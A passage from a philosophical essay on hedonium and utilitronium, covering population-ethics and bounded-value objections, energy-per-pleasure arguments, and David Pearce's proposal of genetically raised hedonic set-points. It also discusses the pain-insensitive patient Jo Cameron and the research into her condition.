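A civilisation would need machines that copy themselves to reach billions of galaxies. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that mines material where it arrives and builds more probes. If each probe built two others, the thirty-fifth generation would number over 20 billion, so the resources needed to build the first one hardly matter. Pearce imagines such probes converting our galaxy into utilitronium, then its neighbours, then the local supercluster. The accelerating expansion of the universe would seem to put everything beyond that out of reach, although Pearce adds that cosmology is in flux. Probes would have to travel much further to reach Moorhouse and MacAskill's 20 billion galaxies.

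Pearce also argues that utilitarians can't discount pleasure merely because it lies in the future. If a shockwave is technically feasible, they seem to have a duty to work towards it now, even if it is thousands of years away. But they might not want the bliss to start as soon as the probes arrive. The paper on dormant aliens assumes that computation takes less energy at lower temperatures, which gives a civilisation that cares about computation a reason to save its energy until the universe is colder. If pleasure is a kind of computation, probes that waited would get more of it from each joule. This reason for waiting would disappear if someone found a way to turn energy into value without computation.

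Converting people and animals into hedonium along with everything else would resemble feeding Nozick's utility monster, a being that gains so much from resources that, under utilitarianism, everyone else's interests should give way to it. *Replication Ethics* (2017) mentions the monster among the cases that trouble many people about utilitarianism. Hedonium might be worse than the monster because there may be nobody to benefit from it.

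One reply is that a civilisation could spare inhabited regions and lose almost nothing. If the affectable universe contains 10²² stars, leaving the solar system alone loses about one part in 10²² of the total, though a strict maximiser would still count that as a loss. A better reply is that a hedonist who isn't a classical utilitarian can regard converting the Earth as mass murder, however much value it would add. MacAskill (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Better Futures*, where he asks which outcomes are best without claiming that people should always bring them about whatever the means.

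### Pleasure per joule and pain per joule

A civilisation that could make hedonium could presumably also make dolorium. Since these two would swamp everything else a hedonist cares about, Shulman estimates the net pleasure in a colonised galaxy as

net pleasure ≈ (energy spent on hedonium × *H*) − (energy spent on dolorium × *D*)

where *H* is the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule and *D* is the pain that dolorium yields per joule. Suppose that 60 units of energy go into hedonium and 40 into dolorium. If *H* and *D* are both 1, the total is +20. If pain is twice as cheap to produce, so that *D* is 2, the total is −20, and an empty galaxy would have been better.

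Shulman expects by default that *H* equals *D*. This is surprising, because human pain seems stronger than human pleasure. Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* observes that for most people, no single emotional event would be worth torture of the same length. Shulman attributes the difference to natural selection. A deadly injury costs an animal far more reproductive success than one act of sex gains it, so it makes sense that the injury hurts more than the sex pleases. But someone designing hedonium would set pleasure to the maximum. If pleasure needs memory or conscious reflection, pain should need them equally.

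In the comments on the essay, the writer Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so if pleasure corresponds to orderly states and pain to disorderly ones, pleasure will always take more energy to create and maintain. Shulman answered that evolution tied pain to bodily damage because animals need to avoid damage, and that artificial minds need not have the same connection. His answer seems right for hedonium as people usually describe it, which doesn't have to respond to anything outside itself. It is less convincing for minds that feel good only when they correctly perceive that the world is going well, because someone must first put the world in order.

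Shulman concluded that even quite weak benevolence would make the future good by hedonistic standards. Another commenter was less hopeful, arguing that if powerful groups want hedonium, their rivals have a reason to threaten them with dolorium, so a future with a lot of one may well contain a lot of the other. There may be little of either if nobody powerful cares about pleasure.

Knutsson (2017) doubts that the comparison has a clear meaning. He points out that nobody could say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient without knowing what a unit of each is. One proposal in the literature is to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in a feeling that a subject can detect. But a machine built to have as many of these as possible might not seem to us to feel anything very strongly. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists a related open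 question, whether the length of an experience should be measured by the clock or as the subject feels it. If a faster chip runs the same blissful minute in half the time, the two measures give different values of *H*.

Some views of pleasure would make *H* zero. Magnus Vinding's reply to Shulman's argument, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, mentions the Epicurean idea that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If so, hedonium would be no better than bare rock, which also feels no pain.

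Knutsson's objection is serious, though people do make rough comparisons between pleasures and pains, and a hedonist doesn't need *H* and *D* to be exactly equal. With the 60–40 split, the future is good as long as *D* is less than one and a half times *H*. But nobody can currently say whether the true ratio is within a factor of a hundred of that threshold, and Shulman's symmetry is more a starting assumption than a finding.

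### Why the densest pleasure could be mild

Most descriptions of hedonium involve overwhelming bliss. But as Knutsson notes, a utilitarian wants the greatest sum of pleasure, which could come from many mild pleasures instead of a few enormous ones. In *The potatium shockwave*, the economist Philip Trammell (2019) gives a reason to expect the mild ones. He considers self-replicating robots that cover planets with pleasure, and supposes that each extra degree of intensity takes more resources than the last. The robots would then produce more pleasure overall by spreading their effort across a larger number of mediocre experiences than by making each planet as blissful as it could be.

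The following numbers are illustrative and are not Trammell's. Suppose that an experience of intensity *u* takes 1 + *u*² units of energy. The 1 is the energy needed to run any conscious mind. A civilisation has 1,000 units available.

| Intensity *u* | Cost of one experience | Pleasure per unit of energy | Total pleasure from 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 400 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 500 |
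| 2 | 5 | 0.40 | 400 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.30 | 300 |
| 10 | 101 | 0.10 | 99 |

In the table, pleasure per unit of energy is highest at an intensity of 1 and by far the lowest at the greatest intensity. Five hundred mild pleasures contain more pleasure in total than one hundred that are each three times as strong.

The answer depends heavily on the resources needed to run a mind at all. If that takes 100 units instead of 1, the best intensity rises to 10, because it no longer makes sense to build a mind that needs so much and then give it only a faint pleasure. The convexity also matters, because if an experience uses 1 + *u* units, the yield is 0.5 at an intensity of 1, 0.75 at 3 and 0.99 at 99, so more intensity is always better. The human brain offers a little evidence for something like this, since it uses roughly the same power whether its owner is ecstatic or bored. Over the range of feelings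 that humans have, more intensity seems to take almost no extra energy, but that may not be true in hardware that has already eliminated every wasted operation.

Trammell adds the qualification that the best level of intensity depends on how long the robots can keep expanding. If they can expand forever, they should do the easiest part of the work on each planet and move on. If their time is limited, expansion brings diminishing returns, because a planet settled near the end has little time left to produce anything. At some point, further effort does more good on the planets they already have, and the best intensity goes up. It also goes up in the illustration if there is room for only a hundred experiences. A hundred at an intensity of 1 would use 200 units of energy and yield 100 units of pleasure, while a hundred at an intensity of 3 would use all 1,000 and yield 300. The reachable universe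 is finite, so the qualification probably applies to it, though how far depends on whether a civilisation would run out of room or energy first.

Minds capable of very intense pleasure may be slow to arrive. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, asked what share of all digital minds' welfare would belong to those with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human, ten years after the creation of the first digital mind. The median forecast was 7.5%, and the most common answer was 0%. Respondents evidently didn't expect enormous pleasures to be an easy early discovery, though ten years is much too short to show what a mature civilisation would build.

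### Vast numbers of small lives

"Potatium" presumably alludes to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a population with another that is twice as large but in which everyone is worse off. If the larger population can be better, we can repeat the step until we reach an enormous population whose members have little more than "muzak and potatoes". On the total view, this population is better than a small one full of wonderful lives, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The essay *The Repugnant Conclusion Isn't* attributes the repugnance to a failure of imagination, and perhaps people do picture these lives as worse than they are. Still, anyone who found some consolation in the thought that hedonium would be ecstatic has less reason to welcome a galaxy of beings who are only mildly content.

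Critical-level views, which were designed partly to avoid Parfit's conclusion, also change what hedonium would be like. Suppose that each experience in the illustration belongs to a separate being, and that the critical level is 1. A civilisation should then maximise (*u* − 1)/(1 + *u*²). The mild pleasures that were best before now contribute nothing, and the best intensity rises to about 2.4. But the best future still consists of one arrangement repeated everywhere, because critical-level views are additive, like the total view.

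On a critical-level view, the value of hedonium depends on what counts as one being. The critical level normally applies to a whole life, so a future of happy but very short-lived beings might have negative value, as Moorhouse and MacAskill note. A block of hedonium could therefore be very bad if every blissful instant in it is a separate life, but very good if the block is a single subject that lasts for a billion years, even though the pleasure might be exactly the same in both cases.

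Views that give weight to average welfare seem to threaten premise 2 more seriously. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion people with welfare 1. We can either raise everyone's welfare to 2 or leave it at 1 and create any number of new people with welfare 1.5. Someone who cares only about the average should choose to raise the existing people's welfare, however many new people we could create. She would have no reason to fill the galaxies unless doing so raised the average.

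Tarsney and Thomas then show that this changes when there is a large background population that our choices don't affect, such as all the animals that have already lived. Suppose there were ten trillion of those, with an average welfare of 0. Raising the ten billion people to 2 brings the overall average to about 0.002. Creating a hundred billion people at 1.5 brings it to about 0.016, so the averagist should now prefer the larger population. To see why, suppose that a background population of size *N* has average welfare *a*. Adding *n* beings with average welfare *x* changes the overall average by

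*n*(*x* − *a*) / (*N* + *n*)

When *N* is huge, this is almost exactly proportional to *n*(*x* − *a*), the newcomers' value on a critical-level view with the level set at *a*. Tarsney and Thomas argue, more tentatively, that variable-value views should behave similarly. If most animals have had poor lives, *a* is low and even potatium would raise the average, so an averagist can't rely on her view to avoid hedonium. It also seems odd that the value of filling a galaxy should depend on how dinosaurs felt, and she might take this as a reason to abandon averagism.

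### Whether copies count

A civilisation that repeats its best arrangement everywhere may produce the same experience in vast numbers of places. Two brains in exactly the same state might have two experiences, or they might share a single one. If they share one, a universe of identical hedonium would contain no more pleasure than a single block.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in identical conscious states have two experiences rather than one. If they shared one, copying a brain in agony would do no harm, which hardly anyone would believe. Bostrom also argues that unreliable or partly parallel hardware can produce a fractional number of identical experiences. An engineer who saved energy by using unreliable parts might therefore get less pleasure than she expected, which is another reason why *H* is hard to estimate.

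A commenter on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* points out that a person can agree with Bostrom about the number of experiences and still deny that two are twice as valuable as one. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a future of identical lives, each as good as possible, could lose almost all value if diversity matters. For example, if the first copy is worth 1 and each further copy is worth half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 2, even if copies fill the universe.

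A hedonist could avoid this objection by making each experience slightly different, perhaps by varying the shade of a colour in the corner of the visual field. If that restores the full value, the objection makes little practical difference. If the differences have to be interesting, the value of an experience depends on what else exists, which contradicts separability. It is also hard to explain in terms of pleasure alone why interesting differences would matter, since each subject feels just as good either way.

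An infinite universe would probably already contain every possible experience, so if identical brains share one experience, making hedonium would achieve nothing. Even if identical copies count separately, adding happiness to an infinite total doesn't make it larger. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* concludes that "better" cannot mean a greater total quantity of happiness in such a universe. It describes a modified principle, under which an agent does the right thing if she increases the happiness of some finite group and affects nobody else. This principle would let a utilitarian go on making hedonium, but she could no longer defend it by comparing totals.

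### Tiny chances and upper limits

Linear views can favor a tiny chance of enormous value over a guaranteed good outcome, which philosophers call fanaticism. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in human extinction. The utopia occupies one star system out of 10²², so even if it used that system perfectly, it would achieve only 10⁻²² of the best feasible value. The gamble's expected value is about 10⁻⁵ of the best feasible value, so on a linear view it is about 10¹⁷ times better, even though it almost certainly ends in extinction. Tarsney and Thomas quote Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² simulated human lives. If that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would save 10³⁰ lives in expectation.

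A defender of linear views can say that they concern only the value of prospects, and that she also accepts a rule against taking such gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow for this, but they think something is wrong with rating the gamble so highly in the first place. Cowen (2001), in *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion*, traces both Parfit's problem and Pascal's Wager to payoffs without an upper bound, which suggests that denying that value can increase without limit would solve both.

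This solution is hard to make work. The most natural version puts a ceiling on the value of the whole universe, so that each extra happy life adds less value as the total rises. But the universe is probably far larger than the part we can affect, and likely contains many other civilisations. Anything humanity adds would therefore change the total only slightly, and a smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range. In practice, someone with this view should act as if each extra happy life added the same value.

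To avoid this, the ceiling has to apply to the difference humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. On such views, one option sometimes ranks above another even though the other gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some, which is a strange ranking for someone who cares about how good the universe is.

They also have to combine good and bad. If they apply separate limits to the two, a very small amount of suffering matters a great deal. Let *g* and *b* be the amounts of good and bad in the future, each measured in star systems' worth, and suppose for illustration that

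*V* = *g*/(1 + *g*) − *b*/(1 + *b*)

A perfect utopia around one star scores 0.5. A civilisation that fills all 10²² star systems with good things scores almost exactly 1. But if one part in 10²² of what it makes is bad, that is a whole star system's worth of bad things, and the score drops to just under 0.5. Ten parts in 10²² would lower it to about 0.09. For comparison, one part in 10²² of global wealth, at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent. If suffering has no lower limit to its badness, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible, even smaller amounts can ruin the future. A hedonist with this view should care much more about keeping suffering out of a small utopia than about converting distant galaxies.

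The remaining option is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. A future with plenty of suffering can then still come close to the limit, as long as the good outweighs the bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a trivial change can then make an enormous difference to a future's value. If a million galaxies of suffering are exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, the future is worth no more than extinction, but adding one utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. They consider this kind of view narrow and rather implausible, but it is the only kind they find on which a wide range of ordinary good futures would count as close to the best.

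Someone who can't decide between these views might average the values they assign. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, common-sense utopia gets 0.8 of the best possible value on each of two bounded views and 0.0001 on a linear one. With equal confidence in all three, the average is about 0.53, which makes hedonium look much less urgent. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this method is mistaken because it treats the best future as equally important on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that news should have reduced the influence of linear views to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give linear views more influence over how much a great future matters, though they admit such comparisons are very difficult.

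Hedonism alone therefore does not entail hedonium. A hedonist who thinks that value has no limit, and that simple minds produce the most pleasure per unit of resource, will want to convert nearly everything she can reach into hedonium. Another hedonist could agree with her about what makes an experience good, but think that the value humanity adds levels off at a modest amount once the good outweighs the bad. He could regard a future with a hundred billion happy people around one star as close to the best possible.

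## Gradients of bliss: well-being that still responds to the world

Someone who would settle for a hundred billion happy people around one star still has to explain what would keep them happy. In his 1995 manifesto, Pearce argued that even in a new Garden of Eden, most people would sometimes be bored, anxious or depressed, because the brain pulls mood back towards its usual level. He proposed engineering minds that would usually be far happier but would still feel better or worse as things went well or badly.

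### Raising the set-point

Psychologists call the level to which a person's mood tends to return the hedonic set-point, and the tendency itself hedonic adaptation or the hedonic treadmill. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay from the blog Qualia Computing, describes a statistical model in which mood wanders at random around a personal "home base". In its simplest form, the model is

change in mood = *k* × (set-point − mood) + random shocks

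where *k* is the speed of recovery. Suppose that someone's set-point is +1 and that she closes half the gap every week. Bad news drops her mood to −7. A week later it is −3, then −1, then 0. If a lottery win lifts her to +9 instead, the joy fades at the same rate, to +5, +3 and +2.

Most attempts to become happier lift mood temporarily without changing its set-point, the level it returns to. Drugs such as heroin and amphetamines are worse than useless, because each dose does less than the one before and withdrawal pushes mood below where it started. Pearce wants to raise the set-point while still letting mood rise and fall in response to events, which uniform bliss would prevent.

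In the 2025 conversation with Raal, Pearce put today's range of feeling at −10 to +10 and imagined a genetically engineered range of +70 to +100. The new range is both higher and wider. If engineers stretched the old range evenly onto the new one, each new score would equal 85 plus 1.5 times the old score. The events and scores below are only illustrations.

| Event | Mood today | Mood after the change |
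|---|---|---|
| Burning a hand | −8 | 73 |
| A dull meeting | −2 | 82 |
| Nothing in particular | 0 | 85 |
| Dinner with friends | 4 | 91 |
| Falling in love | 9 | 98.5 |

The ranking of the events stays the same, so someone who compares how the events feel has the same reasons to avoid the burn and accept the dinner. They also make the same choices between gambles. Today they would prefer a certain +1 to an even chance of +6 or −6, which averages 0. After the change, the gamble averages 85 and the certain option gives 86.5, so they still turn the gamble down.

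The scale is only approximate. Pearce says that +70 would be orders of magnitude richer than our best experiences, which sit at +10, but 70 is only seven times 10. What matters is that the new range is entirely above zero and leaves plenty of room for variation. Some people object that nobody could appreciate happiness without misery for contrast. Pearce replies that people with lifelong depression suffer without happiness for contrast, and that anyone who needs a contrast can have one between pleasure and superpleasure.

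A modest rise in the set-point would not abolish suffering. Suppose that someone's mood varies around her set-point with a standard deviation of 5 points. She would still spend about 5% of her time below zero with a set-point of +8, but practically none with a set-point of +85. In a May 2025 interview with William Joy, Pearce called for several genetic safeguards, in addition to a high set-point, to make feelings below zero physiologically impossible.

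### Why keep the dips?

Pearce rejects uniform bliss mainly because it would destroy intelligence. A mind needs to register when one thing has gone better than another. If it felt equally blissful whether it solved a problem or botched it, its feelings would give it no reason to check its work. In his 2019 essay, Pearce concluded that constant stimulation of the brain's reward circuits is incompatible with critical insight.

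This is convincing for human brains with electrodes in them, but less so for minds designed from scratch, because the signal that guides behaviour might not have to be a feeling. A chess program distinguishes good moves from bad ones by comparing numbers, presumably without feeling any pleasure. A mind could perhaps use a similar signal to correct its mistakes while feeling equally wonderful throughout. Pearce doubts that unconscious machines could ever do everything that conscious minds do, but even if he is right, the blissful mind could still see, remember and reason consciously. His argument therefore also depends on the claim that differences in pleasure, in particular, are indispensable to thought.

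Pearce also doubts that many people would choose undifferentiated bliss, or that it would last. People expect it to erase their identity, whereas a higher set-point seems to preserve their memories and values. Someone who prefers Mozart to Morrissey could keep that preference and be much happier. Pearce thinks the prospect of utilitronium can motivate only the rare person who loves its simplicity. He expects natural selection to work against beings prone to constant ecstasy, because such ecstasy isn't *about* anything, while minds with gradients of bliss could look after themselves indefinitely.

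The reassurance about identity seems to apply only to the early stages. Pearce told Joy that keeping one's values and relationships was the "homely story" he tells conservative audiences, and that in practice the change will transform life in ways we can't imagine. When asked whether human-like minds have a place in the future, he said they don't, and that archaic humans "should be reprogrammed or retired". Editing a few genes for mood would probably preserve the person, but a posthuman mind exploring states we can't conceive of would have little in common with us.

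It is also unclear how many people want even the mild version. *The End of Suffering* (Power, 2006) reports a poll for the BBC in which 72% said they would not take a legal drug that made them happy, even if it had no side effects, though 81% thought the government should aim for the greatest happiness instead of the greatest wealth. Pearce attributes most of the resistance to status quo bias. He asks people to imagine meeting aliens who live in lifelong bliss, and to consider whether they would urge the aliens to bring back suffering. Hardly anyone would, but leaving contented strangers alone is easier than agreeing to be altered in the same way.

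### How a negative utilitarian arrives at paradise

As a negative utilitarian, Pearce holds that only reducing suffering matters, which seems to give him no reason to aim for +85 when +5 would do. He answers that negative utilitarians also want to eliminate boredom, disappointment and even the faintest regret that life isn't better, and that a sublime life would leave nothing to regret.

That argument works only while people can still feel regret. Once engineers have made feelings below zero impossible, nobody suffers from regret at +5, and a strict negative utilitarian should be indifferent between +5 and +85. Pearce can avoid this conclusion because he accepts the label of "lexical" negative utilitarian. In the lexical version, happiness breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering, so +85 is better than +5.

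But this creates a worse problem for him. When futures contain no suffering, the lexical view ranks them by pleasure. Suppose that a civilisation living on gradients of bliss contains 1,000 units of pleasure, and that the same matter would yield a million units as hedonium. Neither future contains any suffering, so the lexical view chooses hedonium, as classical utilitarianism does. Pearce says that negative utilitarianism wouldn't oblige a superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilisation, which is true of the strict version that ignores pleasure. A lexical negative utilitarian could object that the conversion might cause some suffering, but would then have to compare that risk with the chance that a civilisation of complicated minds would one day bring suffering back.

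Pearce nevertheless thinks that classical utilitarianism is a greater threat to intelligent life than negative utilitarianism. He thinks most people are wrong to assume that negative utilitarians would welcome human extinction, because if humans died out tomorrow, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody left who could help them. After suffering has ended, only classical utilitarians would still want to convert everything. Pearce adds that people who couldn't feel despair would be unlikely to release a doomsday pathogen, so ending suffering might itself make extinction less likely.

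Pearce's ranking depends on which comes first, the end of suffering or the means to destroy all life. If suffering ends first, the classical utilitarian is indeed the one to worry about. If the means of destruction come first, a negative utilitarian has a reason to use them immediately, and Pearce has said he would press the off-switch if there were one. He regards the switch as science fiction and wants the law to protect life, but a civilisation that could launch a utilitronium shockwave could presumably also build something close to the switch.

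### The woman who feels no pain

The best evidence that a person can function with very little suffering is a single case. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes a woman who needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after surgeons removed a bone at the base of her thumb. She rated her pain at 0 out of 10, and after a hip replacement the year before she had given a single score of 1. At 70 she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. The woman, Jo Cameron, has since spoken publicly about her life, and Pearce wants scientists to study people like her to learn the pitfalls of being innately happy.

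The gene *FAAH* makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Cameron carries a common variant that weakens this enzyme and a rare deletion in a neighbouring stretch of DNA that the researchers named *FAAH-OUT*. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than the average of four other people, and roughly three times as much of two related substances. Her son, who has the deletion but not the common variant, reports a milder insensitivity to pain.

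In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) tested whether the deletion could explain the weak enzyme. They cut the same stretch out of one copy of the chromosome in human kidney cells, and the cells then made about half as much of the RNA that carries *FAAH*'s instructions. This is good evidence that the deletion reduces the gene's activity, but it is much less clear how that might make someone cheerful. In skin cells from Cameron, 797 genes were at least twice as active as in cells from four other women, and 348 were less than half as active. One of the more active genes makes a protein with known antidepressant effects, but it would be surprising if any single gene explained her mood when more than 1,100 were disturbed.

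The statistics also give reason for doubt. Habib and colleagues found a similar deletion in one of 5,008 chromosomes in a public database, which suggests that about 1 person in 2,500 carries it. Given the frequency they report for the common variant, around 45% of people carry at least one copy. If the two are independent, about 1 person in 5,500 should have both, or about 12,000 people in Britain. A single carrier is a weak basis for this estimate, and some people like Cameron must go unnoticed, since doctors took 66 years to notice her. But it is hard to believe that thousands of people in Britain could go unnoticed while never feeling anxious or needing a painkiller. Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* of a group working on her condition reports that an amateur analyst found a few people with both variants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, and none of them was unusually resistant to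 pain.

Drug trials also suggest that a weak enzyme isn't enough. If it were, drugs that block the enzyme should relieve pain, but Mikaeili and colleagues note that none had reached the clinic after twenty years of development. In 2016 a trial of one such drug killed one participant and put five in hospital. Researchers later traced the harm to the drug's other effects, so blocking the enzyme may be safe, but it hasn't worked very well in adults. Cameron's condition may depend on a third, undiscovered difference, or a lifetime of high anandamide may have effects that a course of pills can't produce.

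### Engineering happier animals and people

Researchers can already reduce some kinds of suffering in animals by altering how genes work. *CRISPR*, a 2025 review of gene editing for anaesthetists, describes a mouse experiment on Nav1.7, a channel that pain-sensing nerves use to send signals. A spinal injection silenced the channel's gene without cutting the DNA. It durably reduced pain in three different tests, and the mice moved normally. The common *FAAH* variant may have a small emotional benefit by itself. According to the 2026 review *Personalized resilience*, women with post-traumatic stress disorder who carry the variant responded better in tasks where people learn and then unlearn a fear.

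None of this raises a set-point. An animal that feels less pain might be no happier the rest of the time, and someone who gets over a fear more easily may still have an ordinary mood. The Far Out Initiative, which Joshua Michael Sparks founded in 2023, is more ambitious. In a fundraising post, *An Update* (2026), it calls for a research programme on the Cameron finding, with the aim of abolishing involuntary suffering in humans and animals. When Astral Codex Ten profiled it, the initiative had ten people, seven of them unpaid, and funds in the very low six figures. Its members had given up on delivering the relevant genes to adults on small rings of DNA, because too few rings got into cells. They planned to edit livestock first and return to humans later.

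Pearce is fairly pessimistic about the pace of progress. He told Joy that routine gene therapy for mood is decades away at best, and that suffering will probably last several more centuries. By September 2025, he told Raal, American companies were offering to screen embryos for IQ, but none offered to screen them for pain threshold or mood. Such screening would let parents choose only among the embryos they already had, and Pearce considers it painfully slow compared with editing.

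We can't infer from the heritability of well-being how far gene editing could raise it. If genes account for 40% of the differences in well-being between people in some country, that figure reflects only the gene variants those people already carry. It leaves out any new variant, however happy that variant would make someone. Nor does it mean that 40% of any one person's happiness is fixed. A breeder or an embryo-screening company can use heritability to get some idea of what existing variation offers, but a set-point of +85 lies far outside that variation.

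### Wanting and liking

The classic evidence about artificial bliss comes from rats with electrodes in their reward circuits. A rat that can stimulate itself by pressing a lever will press until it collapses, ignoring food and sleep. Pearce told Joy that rats that haven't eaten for days will cross an electrified grid for the stimulation but not for food. Unlike a drug user, the rat doesn't seem to develop tolerance to the stimulation.

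In 1995, Pearce took this frenzy as a sign that the experience was wonderful. Thirty years later he told Raal that the rat's "pleasure centres" are probably better described as desire centres. Wanting something means being driven to get it, while liking it means enjoying it when it comes. A smoker can crave a cigarette intensely and get almost nothing from smoking it. The rat's behaviour is excellent evidence of wanting but much weaker evidence of liking. A civilisation that measured pleasure by lever-pressing could therefore spread craving across a galaxy instead of enjoyment.

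Confusing wanting with enjoying could also undermine gradients of bliss. The manifesto emphasizes dopamine because dopamine-driven euphoria makes people more active and interested in more things. But such people might want a great deal and enjoy it only moderately. Pearce now thinks that the mu-opioid system, through which morphine works, is most involved in how good people feel. It is also the system most associated with addiction, which he suggests is one reason mood drugs have improved so little in decades.

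Evidence from human patients is slightly more encouraging. According to *Wireheading Done Right*, patients with brain electrodes feel compelled to stimulate themselves when they are suffering, but can refrain when they already feel good. The essay gives no figures, so this is closer to an anecdote than a finding. If it is true, people with a high happiness set-point would be at less risk of compulsive self-stimulation.

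### Would a dip be enough?

Critics of the proposal can point out that losing pain can be dangerous if nothing replaces it. Children born unable to feel pain often die young, in some cases because they don't notice a burn. Cameron survived, but she often smelled her burning flesh before she realised anything was wrong. Her case shows that a person can live a full life with very little pain, but also that pain is useful as a warning of injury.

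Pearce would supply a new signal. Nick Bostrom, whom Power interviewed, accepts this in principle. He says that someone who removed the pain of touching a hot stove would need another system to withdraw the hand quickly, and that replacing psychological pain would be much more complicated. A reflex could handle the stove, but a slower problem, such as a failing business or a lump in the breast, requires the person to stop what she is enjoying and attend to it. Pain is good at interrupting people, and a fall from 91 to 76 might be large enough to do the same. But Cameron's mind doesn't work this way, and nobody has built one that does.

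A dip in well-being can motivate someone without amounting to suffering, because people can want something better while still liking what they have. For example, people leave an enjoyable party to see a film they expect to enjoy more, without the party having to become unpleasant first. It is unclear whether this kind of wanting can ever be as urgent as the wish to pull one's hand off a hot stove.

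A higher set-point would change decisions about risking death, even if every dip worked perfectly. Suppose a woman wants as much total happiness over her life as possible. Her mood averages +2, and a day's rock climbing would lift it by 4 points for that day. The climb has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing her, in which case she would lose 15,000 days of life. The expected loss is 1.5 days at +2, or 3 points, so she should go. After the change, her mood averages +88 and the climb is worth 6 points, but the expected loss is 1.5 days at +88, or 132 points. She should now stay at home, and she should probably be more careful about everyday risks such as stairs.

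In Power's article, the psychiatrist Bruce Charlton objected to Pearce that societies of perfectly happy people would lose out to societies that kept their citizens less happy and more driven. Pearce answered that happiness goes with assertiveness, and that submissive rats on Prozac stop giving way to others. Charlton accepted that happy people are often very driven, but still expected a society that calibrated its citizens for sacrifice to win.

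If drive depends only on the differences between moods, Charlton is wrong, because those differences survive the change. But people with so much to lose might be reluctant to fight, explore or test a new vaccine, and a rival with a population at +2 could exploit that. Engineers could make the happy population less concerned with staying alive than a hedonist would recommend, but they would then be designing people whose choices didn't maximise their own happiness.

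### Grief and moral concern

Cameron's first husband had bipolar disorder and killed himself. In the account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she recalls looking at the state he was in and thinking that maybe it was good, and she was back at work the day after the funeral. She insists she isn't cold. She says you help a person as much as you can, and when you can't help them any more, you help everyone else. She taught children with special needs and had a reputation for kindness and patience. She also attends protests and cries at sad films.

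It would be unfair to conclude that she didn't love him. Her life suggests that kindness and political conviction can exist without much personal distress, although one case can't show that they generally would. It is harder to say whether she grieved. On Pearce's scale, a widow might fall from 95 to 72 and stay there for a year. She might behave just like a grieving person today, even though every moment of her mourning felt better than the happiest day of anyone now alive. A hedonist would see this as pure gain. Many other people think it *ought* to hurt when someone you love dies, and that a mourner in bliss has failed to take in what happened.

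Pearce claims that his programme is compatible with almost any ethical theory, including Aristotle's, as long as the theory doesn't require preserving involuntary suffering. The example of the mourning widow shows that this condition rules out more theories than it seems to. Anyone who thinks painful feelings are sometimes the right response to the world has a reason to keep a few of them, even if they agree to abolish depression, toothache and most of what Pearce objects to.

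Pearce's view has an internal problem with moral concern. He holds that people know suffering is bad because they have suffered, and that a being with no feelings could never understand this. He also hopes that unpleasant experience will eventually become inconceivable. If he is right and his hope comes true, our descendants won't know what is wrong with pain. This would do no harm in a universe without pain, but they might find suffering animals on another planet, or have to decide whether to create a new kind of mind that could be hurt. Pearce admits to Raal that he sometimes wishes meat-eaters could feel a hint of what a factory-farmed pig feels, so that they would reconsider, and our descendants might need the same hint. They could keep records and firm rules against causing pain, but they would have to take the rules on trust.

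### A final goal or a stage on the way

Pearce recommends gradients of bliss to strict classical utilitarians only for the foreseeable future, and a strict maximiser would eventually abandon them. Classical utilitarians accept dips in mood only because they make intelligent behaviour possible. Once reliable machines could maintain the civilisation, nobody would need to feel a dip again. If moods average 85, holding everyone at 100 would add nearly 18% to the total. Getting rid of thought would add far more. If perception, memory and planning take nine-tenths of a mind's energy, using all of that energy for pleasure could increase the new total up to tenfold.

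Pearce is ambivalent about this. He tells Raal that a civilisation living on gradients could exist within a vast expanse of hedonium, a compromise only slightly short of the classical utilitarian's maximum. But in the 2019 essay he points out that people rarely complain of an orgasm lasting too long, and he asks whether it is so outrageous to see life's history as a stepping stone to cosmic nirvana. Someone who is content with that view of history has little reason to defend the gradients once they stop being useful.

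Someone who wants gradients of bliss to last needs a reason that still holds once machines are competent. The appeal to intelligence doesn't, unless understanding the world has value apart from the pleasure it brings. Personal identity might be a better reason, but Pearce questions whether an enduring self is a coherent idea, and a hedonist has no reason to care about selves that produce less pleasure than the alternative. Strict negative utilitarianism permits the gradients to continue, but it equally permits hedonium or an empty universe. Pearce predicts that people who control their own moods will choose ever higher settings, since anyone would rather be a hedonic trillionaire than a hedonic billionaire. If they care only about pleasure, they will keep choosing higher settings even when the next one leaves them unable to think.

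## Flourishing as the goal: what it adds and what it costs

Anyone who would stop increasing pleasure before it put an end to thought must believe that something besides pleasure matters. If the goal is flourishing, a good future must include knowledge, friendship, autonomy and achievement as well as pleasure, and a blissful future without them is a failure. Philosophers disagree about why those things belong in the goal, and about whether they benefit someone who doesn't enjoy them. Both questions matter more to a civilisation that designs its own minds than they do to people today.

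### What makes something part of flourishing

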